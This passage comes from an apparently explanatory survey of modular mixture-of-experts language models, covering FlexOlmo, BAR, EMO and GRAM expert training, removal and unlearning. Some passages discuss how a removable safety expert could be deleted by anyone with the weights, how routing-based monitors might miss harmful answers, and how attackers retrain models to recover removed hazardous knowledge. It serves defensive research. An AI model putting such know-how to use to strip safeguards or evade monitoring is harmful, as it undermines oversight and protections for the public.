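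The seed model's training data also limits how much removing an expert can make the system forget. When the seed was trained on all eight domains, removing the relevant expert raised average perplexity by 9.4. When it was trained only on JavaScript code, the increase was 13.6. Li and colleagues therefore guarantee forgetting only if the seed was never trained on the domain. In a larger version with 64 domains, the researchers started later experts from weighted averages of earlier ones, so deleting an early expert would not remove anything the later experts had acquired from it.

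In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined separately trained models into one network. They trained three copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and kept the original as a fourth expert. In each layer, the four models' feed-forward blocks became the experts of an MoE layer. They averaged the remaining parameters, including those for attention, added a router, and trained the whole network on all the data together. The combined network's average score was 47.9, compared with 40.7 for Llama 2 7B and 43.4 for the same four models combined by the Branch-Train-Merge method.

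After joint training, an expert's name no longer reliably indicated what it was used for. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert heavily for every kind of task and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, the code expert became the most used for both code and mathematics. For school mathematics problems, the router chose the code expert and the original Llama 2 most often.

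Freezing the experts during a shorter joint stage barely changed the average score. The knowledge from separate training therefore seems to stay in the experts, while joint training mostly adapts the router and the averaged layers. But joint training exposes those layers to everyone's data, so deleting the mathematics expert no longer guarantees that the influence of the mathematical data is removed. Building the model also requires pooling the data.

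### How FlexOlmo assembles a router without pooling data

A hospital or a newspaper may want to contribute to a model without handing over its documents. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed for this situation at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The model has a token-level router, but no party needs everyone's data at any stage.

1. A developer trains a dense model on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
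2. Each owner turns the copy into an MoE model with two experts per layer, both starting as copies of the public feed-forward block.
3. The owner freezes the public expert and all the shared layers, and trains only the other expert and its part of the router on the private data.
4. The owner sends back the trained expert and its part of the router, but no documents.
5. The developer puts all the experts side by side in one model.

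The last step works because a router's table of weights has one row for each expert:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}, \qquad h_i = r_i \cdot x + b_i$$

The score $h_i$ of expert $i$ on a token with vector $x$ depends only on that expert's row of the router matrix and a constant $b_i$. Each owner can therefore train one row, and the developer can stack the rows. An owner's row starts as an average of vectors that a separate model computes to summarize the owner's documents. The public row $r_{\text{pub}}$ stays frozen to keep scores from different owners on a common scale.

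The owners' experts have competed only with the public expert, not with one another, so the constant $b_i$ is negative to compensate. Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 on a token, the news expert 2.3 and the code expert 2.1. A constant of −0.2 lowers the news expert's score to 2.1, which is still above the public expert's, and the code expert's to 1.9, which is below it. An owner's expert therefore has to outscore the public expert by a margin, which keeps its use closer to the kind of text it was trained on.

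The developer can also tune the assembled router on public documents that resemble the private ones. Each owner selects the public documents with a small classifier, so this stage doesn't require sharing private text either.

### What the separate experts added

The public model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Shi and colleagues then trained seven experts on 50 billion tokens each. The experts' data sets, mostly stand-ins for closed data, covered news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. To make the news set, they used a classifier to pick out news articles from a public web collection and excluded those articles from the public training data. The Reddit set consisted of academic questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit posts. The final model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion per token,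 running four of its eight experts.

The table gives scores for some of the task categories. Branch-Train-Merge here combines the two most suitable models for each input.

| Task | Public model | Best single expert | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
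| General exam questions (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo's average score is 10% higher than Branch-Train-Merge's, though nearly half of the difference comes from mathematics, and Branch-Train-Merge is better at coding. Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the public model, but the averages in their results give an improvement of 24% for this model and 30% for a smaller version with four experts.

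In tests of the smaller version, training each expert beside the frozen public model raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7 before router tuning. Branch-Train-MiX scored 40.0 when its joint training stage used only public data, as it would have to if the data owners refused to share.

### Withdrawing an expert

To withdraw, an owner asks the developer to delete one expert and its row of the router, which requires no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and performed about the same on unrelated tasks.

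This removes the private data more completely than DEMix does, because the data never affected the shared layers. Router tuning weakens the guarantee slightly, since it adjusts every row of the router while the expert is still present and uses documents selected for their resemblance to the private ones. An owner who objects can insist on the untuned router, which lowers the final model's average score from 52.4 to 51.3. Withdrawing the expert also doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

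The guarantee covers data, not abilities. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing before it had a news expert, so it would still be able to write news if that expert were deleted. GRAM, a method based on removable modules, is designed for the different goal of removing dangerous capabilities.

An owner's data can also leak while the expert is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced the continuation. At least one attempt did so for 0.7% of documents with FlexOlmo, 1.6% with a dense model trained on the same data, and 0.1% with the public model, which had not trained on them. They considered these rates probably an upper bound because mathematics was their smallest closed set and the expert saw it about three times. But their own figures show that the Reddit set was smaller,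 with 9.9 billion tokens compared with 20.3 billion for mathematics, so an expert trained on 50 billion tokens of Reddit data would have seen that set about five times. For owners with sensitive documents, they recommend differential privacy, a training method that formally limits what a model can reveal about its data.

FlexOlmo meets the limited-information test during training, because the news expert is not trained on other owners' documents. It does not meet the test in use, because the news expert then takes the whole residual stream as input, like any other expert.

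### Training new behaviour separately

FlexOlmo's experts mainly added knowledge. Developers also use a stage called post-training to teach models to follow instructions, call external tools and refuse harmful requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to make this stage modular too in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. Their method, BAR, adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model. They train each one alongside a frozen expert that preserves the original model's abilities.

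Freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. Tool use requires new tokens that mark a call to a tool, and an expert cannot learn them while the embeddings and output layer are frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with these layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. Mathematics training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made no progress until the researchers unfroze the other shared layers, particularly attention. The researchers therefore let each team change some or all of the shared layers and averaged the versions afterwards. They then trained the router on 5% of the instruction examples from all four domains, so this step needs a small pool of everyone's data.

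The combined model averaged 49.1, compared with 31.3 for the original. Repeating post-training on all the domains together gave 47.8. Repeating the earlier training on large domain collections as well gave 50.5, but required going back to a checkpoint from before post-training.

BAR provides the most direct evidence on replacing one expert. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than 0.5 points. Replacing the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2, again with little change elsewhere. The other experts did not change, but the rest of the model probably did, because reinforcement learning changes an expert's copy of the attention layers and all the experts use an average of these copies.

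The mathematics expert also depended on most of the others running. The model scored 56.2 in mathematics with all five experts running on each token, but 23.4 with two, about the same as the original model. The mathematics expert and its frozen partner had scored 55.8 by themselves, so it seems the router did not reliably select the right experts.

The combined model's score on safety tests rose from 74.9 to 94.0 after the researchers added a separate safety expert. But if much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests sits in one removable part, anyone with access to the weights could take it out.

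### Whether fixed domains limit performance

All these methods require someone to divide the data in advance, but real text does not divide neatly, as DEMix's results on web pages and Reddit showed. A document about a medical lawsuit, for example, belongs to two domains, and an expert trained on only one of them cannot learn from the other.

FlexOlmo partly avoids this problem because its labels determine only which data an expert learns from. When the model runs, its token-level router can draw on several owners' experts for a passage about a medical lawsuit.

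To measure how much performance is still lost by training experts separately, Shi and colleagues trained ordinary MoE models on the pooled data from four domains. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary model trained with the same compute, but on only half as much data, scored 46.3. Another, trained on the same amount of data with twice the compute, scored 51.5. Separate training was therefore competitive for the compute it used, but it did not match the better of the two models trained on pooled data.

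Dividing the data by domain can also help. When Li and colleagues trained eight models on random portions of the data instead, the combination was much worse, with a perplexity of 18.9 compared with 14.6 for domains. The division can also be automatic. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) describes a successor to Branch-Train-Merge that clusters documents automatically, and EMO learns groups of experts from document boundaries. But an automatic cluster may mix documents from many owners, and then no single owner could withdraw their data by deleting an expert.

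### Who can replace an expert

The table shows how far each method allows a team to work independently.

| Method | What a team can train by itself | What the team needs from others | What requires pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | An expert for an added domain | The frozen model | The original model |
| Branch-Train-Merge | A complete model | A common seed | Nothing after the seed |
| Branch-Train-MiX | A complete model, before merging | A common seed | Joint training after merging |
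| FlexOlmo | An expert and its router row | The frozen public model | Nothing |
| BAR | An expert and its own version of some shared layers | The original model and general instruction data | Router training |

BAR needs the general instruction data because training an expert only on its own domain damages other abilities. The mathematics expert's overall score was 36.8 with the general data and 25.8 without it, below the original model's 31.3.

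FlexOlmo comes closest to passing the independent-replacement test, because an owner can retrain an expert on new documents and submit the result without involving the other owners. According to Ai2, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen have taken up the approach, independently developing FlexMoRE, whose experts are also trained separately and used together.

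This independence lasts only as long as the common model stays the same, because a new version will generally use different vector representations. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading the original model currently requires retraining every domain expert. The same presumably applies to FlexOlmo, whose experts are also fitted closely to the public model. Every owner would have to retrain whenever the developer released a new version, and an owner that had deleted its documents could not. A separate translation service that exchanges ordinary text with other programs would not have this problem, because its developers could keep using the old model.

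## EMO: expert groups learned from document boundaries

Training experts separately requires someone to sort the text into domains first. Most training text already has a rougher division that costs nothing, the boundary between one document and the next. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, used that boundary to train a mixture-of-experts model whose experts form groups by subject, although nobody told the model what the subjects were. (Another 2026 paper, *EMO: Frustratingly Easy Progressive Training of Extendable MoE*, uses the same name for an unrelated method that adds experts in the course of training.)

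EMO was designed so that a few experts can handle one subject on their own, while all the experts together still make a good general model. Ordinary training rarely produces such groups. Experts trained that way tend to specialize in particular words or parts of speech, so a single article can use most of them.

### One pool of experts per document

Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them share experts. During training, each MoE layer handles a document in four steps.

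1. The router computes its usual shares for every token.
2. It averages each expert's share over the whole document.
3. The $d$ experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. Each token chooses its experts from the pool only, after the router rescales the shares within the pool to add up to 1.

In symbols, for a document of $T$ tokens in which the router gives expert $i$ a share $p_i(t)$ on token $t$:

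$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i(t), \qquad D = \{\text{the } d \text{ experts with the largest } \bar{p}_i\}, \qquad \hat{p}_i(t) = \frac{p_i(t)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_j(t)} \ \text{ for } i \in D$$

Experts outside $D$ get a share of zero. The invented example below has four tokens and six experts, three of which are in the pool. Two experts run on each token. The numbers are the router's shares in percent.

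| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Ordinary choice | Choice within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| virus | 4 | 40 | 28 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| infects | 4 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 27 | 37 | 5 and 6 | 2 and 5 |
| cells | 4 | 36 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Average | 13 | 26 | 17 | 11 | 20 | 13 | | |

Experts 2, 3 and 5 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary router would have used all six experts across these four words. Under the pool rule, "The" is no longer routed to either of its top two experts, and "infects" is no longer routed to expert 6. Expert 5's share for "infects" rises from 27% to 49% because the three pool members' shares, which totalled 55%, are rescaled to 100%.

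The experts in this pool now have to learn to process "the" in texts about viruses, while those in a football report's pool have to learn it for football. This makes the groups more self-sufficient, but they probably also duplicate some of one another's knowledge, which Dai and colleagues designed DeepSeekMoE to avoid. EMO's one shared expert can take over some of the common work.

Two articles about viruses get similar pools only if the router learns to give their tokens similar scores, because the rule does not specify subjects. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the announcement of the model, presents this learned grouping as an advantage over FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX. If a developer fixes the domains in advance, it is not obvious which experts should handle a new kind of task that users bring later.

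### Balancing over many documents

The pool rule conflicts with load balancing if a developer balances the load over too few documents at a time. Suppose the three experts in the example share the document's tokens evenly, and the router's average shares match their actual use. The usual penalty for uneven use is then 6 × (3 × 1/9), or 2, which is twice its minimum. Training can lower it only by spreading the document over more experts, which the pool rule is meant to prevent. Now suppose the batch also contains a football report of the same length, whose tokens are split evenly among its own pool of experts 1, 4 and 6. Every expert then processes a sixth of the tokens, and the penalty falls to 1.

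Developers often compute the penalty separately for the few documents on each group of chips, because that requires less communication. When Wang, Bhagia and Min did this, training became unstable, so they counted expert use across all the groups instead, as Qwen3's developers had. The penalty then pushes different documents toward different experts while still allowing each document to use only its own pool of experts.

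The choice of pool size $d$ also mattered. In a small-scale trial, the researchers fixed it at 32 experts. The model scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam when they kept the best 32 experts for each group of subjects, but only 33.6% with all 128. It had learned to work with 32 experts and did worse with more to choose from. The researchers then drew the pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to all 128. With that change, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

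This makes the rule less restrictive than it may seem. The average pool contains about 68 of the 127 experts the router can choose from, so a typical document has access to about half the experts in each layer.

### What the full model gives up

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, including the shared one, and eight run on each token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens of the text collection used to train OLMoE, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens. They also trained an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture on the same data, so the two differ only in how they were trained to route tokens. The table gives scores for the complete models.

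| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min say that EMO matches the ordinary model, but it scores lower on everything except MMLU. A smaller pair of models, trained on 130 billion tokens, shows the same pattern, with EMO slightly ahead on MMLU and slightly behind on the other four benchmarks. The pool rule therefore probably lowers scores by about one or two points. Both models are weak by current standards, and the results don't show whether the method would work in a model a hundred times larger.

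### Keeping the experts for one subject

To cut the model down to one subject, the researchers ran it on example questions, ranked the experts in each layer by their average share, and kept only the highest-ranked. They did this separately for 16 groups of MMLU subjects, 13 MMLU-Pro subjects and GSM8K, and tested each reduced model on its own subject. The table gives the scores without retraining.

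| Experts kept | MMLU: ordinary | MMLU: EMO | MMLU-Pro: ordinary | MMLU-Pro: EMO | GSM8K: ordinary | GSM8K: EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 9.5 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min summarize EMO's loss as about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts and 3 points with 12.5%, compared with 10 and 15 points for the ordinary model. The losses vary by test. With 16 experts, the ordinary model lost 17.8 points on MMLU but only 9.8 on MMLU-Pro, where that drop took it to the level of guessing and it could hardly lose more.

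EMO's losses are also somewhat larger than they look, because guessing earns 25% on MMLU. The full model scored only 17.8 points above chance, and with 16 experts it lost 2.9 points, about a sixth of that margin. Even so, the difference between EMO and the ordinary model is large. With eight experts, EMO could still work out how much longer Harry slept than James, while the ordinary model just repeated "2005".

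Fine-tuning the reduced models on the subject did not close the gap. With 16 experts, the ordinary model's GSM8K score rose to 16.4 and EMO's rose to 28.3, about the same as the full EMO model's score after fine-tuning. One test question, preceded by a few worked examples, was enough to choose a group of EMO's experts that did about as well as one chosen with hundreds of questions. The choice clearly matters, because randomly chosen experts soon fell to the level of guessing as their number shrank.

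Like the extracted translators, a reduced EMO model passes the use-alone test because it includes a copy of the shared layers. With 32 experts per layer, it has about 4 billion parameters. It can also outperform a small model trained from scratch. In the smaller-scale experiments, EMO's best 32 experts scored 38.5 on MMLU after fine-tuning, while a model that had only 32 experts from the start scored 37.1. On MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, however, the reduced models did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it isn't a single domain. They take the weaker result as a sign that EMO's abilities are divided among separate groups of experts, since a mix of questions needs several groups at once.

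None of these results shows that a reduced model is limited to its subject. The researchers did not test the mathematics version on history questions, and it might have kept other abilities, as the mathematics version of DeepSeek-R1 did.

### Health articles and definite articles

The researchers also examined what the experts specialized in. They recorded the router's shares for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped tokens with similar routing into 32 clusters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote a short description of each cluster.

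The ordinary model's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". EMO's included health and wellness, news reporting, US politics and elections, and film and book reviews. In Ai2's example of a health article, nearly all the tokens fall in EMO's health cluster. The ordinary model's largest cluster for the same text is possessives and definite articles, which also includes tokens from any other text that uses "the" or "your".

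Separate documents on the same subject share a cluster. This is more informative than the clustering of tokens within one document, which is expected because the training rule pushed them together. The first tokens of documents have their own cluster, but from the second token on, EMO usually adopts a routing pattern that often stays stable for the rest of the document.

A second analysis used web pages sorted into 24 topics defined by people. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical expert use, most pairs of topics scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO. Early layers showed little division by topic in either model. The paper gives the sample size as 20 million documents, but the script in Ai2's *EMO* code release collects about 20 million tokens, which would be far fewer documents.

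### Changing the experts after training

An existing model can acquire some of this structure late in training. The researchers took the ordinary model after its trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only in the final stage of 50 billion tokens. With 32 experts kept, the converted model scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 30.8 for the ordinary model and 41.4 for EMO. About 5% more training gained three quarters of the benefit on that test, which could spare owners of large MoE models from retraining from scratch.

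They also tried updating part of the model in a preliminary experiment. They extracted a group of 32 experts, trained it further, and put the retrained experts back in place of the old ones. The full model improved but did not do as well as the retrained group by itself, possibly because its router still sent some tokens to experts that had not been retrained. Wang, Bhagia and Min call this early evidence that groups can be trained independently and put back later.

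The trial is weak evidence that experts can be replaced independently. The paper gives no scores for it and does not report whether performance on other subjects got worse, which a developer would most need to know before accepting an expert from another team. The new experts were also later versions of the old ones, so the trial did not test experts from a different model.

### A sufficient group may not be removable

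The experiments on EMO show that a group of experts is sufficient for a task, but not that deleting the group would remove the ability and leave everything else working. For example, 32 experts may be enough to answer biology questions while the other 96 can answer many of them too.

EMO's results give some reason to expect that deleting one subject's experts would leave other subjects working. If 32 experts are enough for history, deleting experts outside that group should do little harm to history. But the groups can overlap. Two pools of the average size, 68 of the 127 experts, must share at least nine, so deleting all the experts that biology uses could damage other subjects.

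There is much less reason to expect that the model would lose its knowledge of biology. Biological facts also occur in news reports, court opinions and cookery pages, which have their own pools of experts. If a biology article happened to get a large pool during training, it could have changed almost any expert in the layer. Training on all the articles also changed the attention components and the shared expert, which stay in the model whichever group an engineer deletes.

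The paper, its appendices and the evaluation scripts that Ai2 released don't include an experiment that deletes a subject's experts and tests the rest of the model. The scripts keep between 8 and 128 experts for a task and test the model on that task. It would be simple to delete the 32 highest-ranked experts for biology, keep the other 96, and test the model on biology and every other subject. Outsiders could do this because both EMO and the ordinary model are public.

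In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) did run a removal test on other MoE models, using experts they had added for the purpose. Deleting these experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its score on questions about hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3. Unlike EMO, their training method let no experts except the added ones learn from the hazardous text. Some hazardous knowledge still remained in the original experts and the shared layers, and the researchers needed an additional step to remove it.

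### Proposals for access and monitoring

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest several untested uses for EMO's groups. An app for children could switch off the groups associated with gambling, spam and adult content. A developer could make biomedical experts available only for some purposes, which might be an alternative to removing dangerous material from the training data.

Both proposals depend on the missing removal test. They also require a way to identify the experts that correspond to a cluster. The gambling cluster is a set of tokens with similar routing, and the experts that process those tokens most often may also be important for pages about probability or football. An app that switched them off could lose harmless abilities and still explain how to place a bet.

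The researchers also propose monitoring which experts run. If a model answers a mathematics question while strongly using experts for creative writing or low-quality web pages, the mismatch might deserve a closer look. This needs only a record of the routing, so it could work even if none of the groups can be removed. But a word problem about a novelist might produce the same mismatch, and a harmful answer to a medical question could come from the expected experts. The signal's usefulness would depend on how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real problems, which the researchers do not measure.

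## GRAM: modules that can be removed to take away a capability

EMO's training rule does not control what the rest of the network learns about a subject, so deleting one group of experts may not remove the model's ability in that subject. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which parts of a network learn a subject by letting chosen text change only chosen parameters during training.

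### Choosing what learns from which text

Gradient routing cancels some of the changes that training would otherwise make to a network's parameters, depending on the text. In its simplest form, the rule for one parameter $\theta_j$ is:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $L(z)$ is the prediction error on text $z$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The mask $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the parameter may learn from that text and 0 if it may not. The whole network still makes the prediction. Suppose the mask for virology text is 0 everywhere except in one small group of neurons. Whatever the network learns from that text then goes into that group, which an engineer can delete after training.

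Cloud and colleagues used a variant that blocks the error signal as it passes backward through a few layers. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests, and tried to remove its ability to predict those stories. They compared the result with data filtering, which means training a new model from scratch without the unwanted text. Researchers usually treat filtering as the standard for removal because a model cannot learn from text that isn't in its training data.

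When every tree story had a label, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on tree stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, although the model also got worse at other stories. The researchers attribute the stronger removal to an effect they call absorption. Labelled tree stories train the chosen neurons to predict words about trees. Those neurons also run on the unlabelled tree stories, where they reduce the error, so the rest of the model has less to learn. With filtering, the whole model learns from any tree story the filter misses.

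The researchers also routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to a small group of neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the group at first hurt the model's performance more on general web text than on hazard-related biology text. After the researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text and then retrained it on two biology examples, its error was 0.18 above the original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

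Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reduced this side effect in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) with a variant called SGTM (selective gradient masking). Text labeled "harmless" runs with the removable part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text labeled "remove" changes only the removable part. Any other text trains the whole network as usual.

In one test, researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the module assigned to Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. The remaining network had learned only as much Spanish from this unlabeled text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

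They also used SGTM to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, SGTM removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text for the SGTM model, the same as for the model trained with the stricter filter. That is about two thirds of the biology in the original training text. After RMU, a method for making a finished model unlearn something, restoring it took only 13 million tokens.

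### A core and four modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several domains at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), could let a developer offer a vetted laboratory a model with virology knowledge and offer everyone else the same model without that knowledge. The company AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic.

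GRAM adds a few neurons to every feed-forward block. They form small modules, one for each restricted domain, alongside the usual block, which the researchers call the core:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Core}(x) + \sum_i m_i\, A_i(x)$$

$A_i(x)$ is the output of module $i$, and the switch $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the larger experiments, each module is a tenth as wide as the core block. The text's label determines the switch settings during training, and the operator chooses them afterwards. A model with four modules has 16 possible configurations. GRAM has no router, so it is not an MoE model in the usual sense, although the conference abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls it a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts.

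The table shows the training rules, with virology as the example. "Core" here includes the attention components and embeddings.

| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General, most batches | Core | Core |
| General, other batches | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology, some batches | Core and virology module | Both |
| Virology, other batches | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

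In the model with 800 million parameters, a random module was active on 20% of the general batches, which trained the core to work with modules on or off. The core also learned from about half of the virology batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen during training on dual-use text (text with both beneficial and harmful uses).

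### What a compute ratio of 0.5 means

The researchers compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary dense model trained on all the text. The compute ratio gives the point in the baseline's training at which it had made equally good predictions:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\text{model's error})}{s(\text{baseline's final error})}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a given error on text from one domain. In an invented example, the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology is 2.40 after 5,000 steps and 2.24 at the end. A model with an error of 2.40 has a compute ratio of 0.5, because the baseline reached that error halfway through training.

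This does not mean that the model has lost half its knowledge of virology. Error falls quickly at first and slowly later, so in this example the model's error is only 7% higher than the baseline's. Even a filtered model scores well above 0 on most domains, because it learns grammar, the style of scientific papers and some of the subject from general text. The experiments can show whether deleting a module works as well as filtering, but not whether either method makes a model safe.

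### Stories about aliens and bygone eras

The first experiment used 2 million children's stories on 48 topics and models with 26 million parameters. Four topics got a module each, and the other 44 served as general text. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one on the 44 general topics alone and four on those topics plus a different one of the remaining four. The table gives compute ratios.

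| Topic | Filtered model without the topic | GRAM, all modules off | GRAM, topic's module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

GRAM closely matches filtering on every topic. But neither method removes much of the ability to predict stories about bygone eras, presumably because old castles and villages also appear in stories on other topics.

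In one example, the prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with Samuel seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The more often the core learns from the special topics, the less deletion can remove. In trials, the removed topics scored an average of 0.69 when the core never learned from them and 0.89 when it always did. The score for general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97 over the same range, so better isolation made the whole model somewhat weaker. With 20 special topics instead of four, the average for removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74. DEMix, a predecessor with no shared core block, scored only 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep.

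### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The general text in the second experiment was 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Each of the four special domains had about 40 million tokens. Three were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, respectively. The fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that represented specialist code.

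The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and with two methods that need less compute, LoRA adapters and MaxEnt. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights. The researchers trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each domain. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text from the unwanted domain. The table gives average compute ratios over five configurations, one with no special domain and four with one each. The last column shows how far performance on the removed domains recovered after further training on them.

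| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed domains, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Filtering required five training runs, while GRAM produced all five configurations in one. GRAM also did better than filtering on the domains it kept. Roland and colleagues suggest that learning about one special domain helps with the others. They also sampled the special text three or four times as often as usual when training GRAM, which probably contributed to its better results.

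The scores differ widely between domains, which the averages don't show. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The overall average implies a virology score of about 0.7 with that module off, if the other scores vary little between configurations. Deletion therefore removed nearly all of what the baseline had learned about Lisp, but much less of what it had learned about the three domains that matter for safety. Lisp has an unusual syntax, and the researchers had taken it out of the general code, whereas the general text probably still contained a good deal about cells, atoms and computer networks.

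For the last column of the table, the researchers imitated an attacker by training each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain, repeated up to 200 times. MaxEnt had seemed to remove the most knowledge beforehand, but its score rose almost to the baseline's, so it had mostly hidden the knowledge. GRAM and filtering both resisted the retraining much better, though GRAM regained nearly twice as much as filtering did (0.09 against 0.05). LoRA adapters did slightly better than GRAM at both removal and resistance, possibly because their frozen base model had never seen the special text.

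### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, with more training text for larger models. Each model kept virology and had the other three domains removed. The table gives average compute ratios for the removed domains at four of the sizes.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after further training | GRAM, after further training |
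|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Roland and colleagues describe this in their summary as a growing gap on virology, but the figures are for Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity. At 800 million parameters, much of the drop in the average comes from the very low score for Lisp.

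The falling ratios suggest that larger models learn more things from specialist text that they could not learn from general text. But the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines are much better. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters corresponds to a model of that size trained on roughly 42 billion tokens, while a ratio of 0.70 at 50 million parameters corresponds to a model of that size trained on about 0.7 billion tokens. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models remain better at the removed domains in absolute terms. A developer therefore cannot rely on a falling ratio to keep a model below a fixed level of danger.

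The growing resistance to further training needs a similar qualification, because the simulated attacker always had the same half a million tokens. That was about a fifth of the smallest model's text in one special domain, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. A real attacker could collect more text for a larger model.

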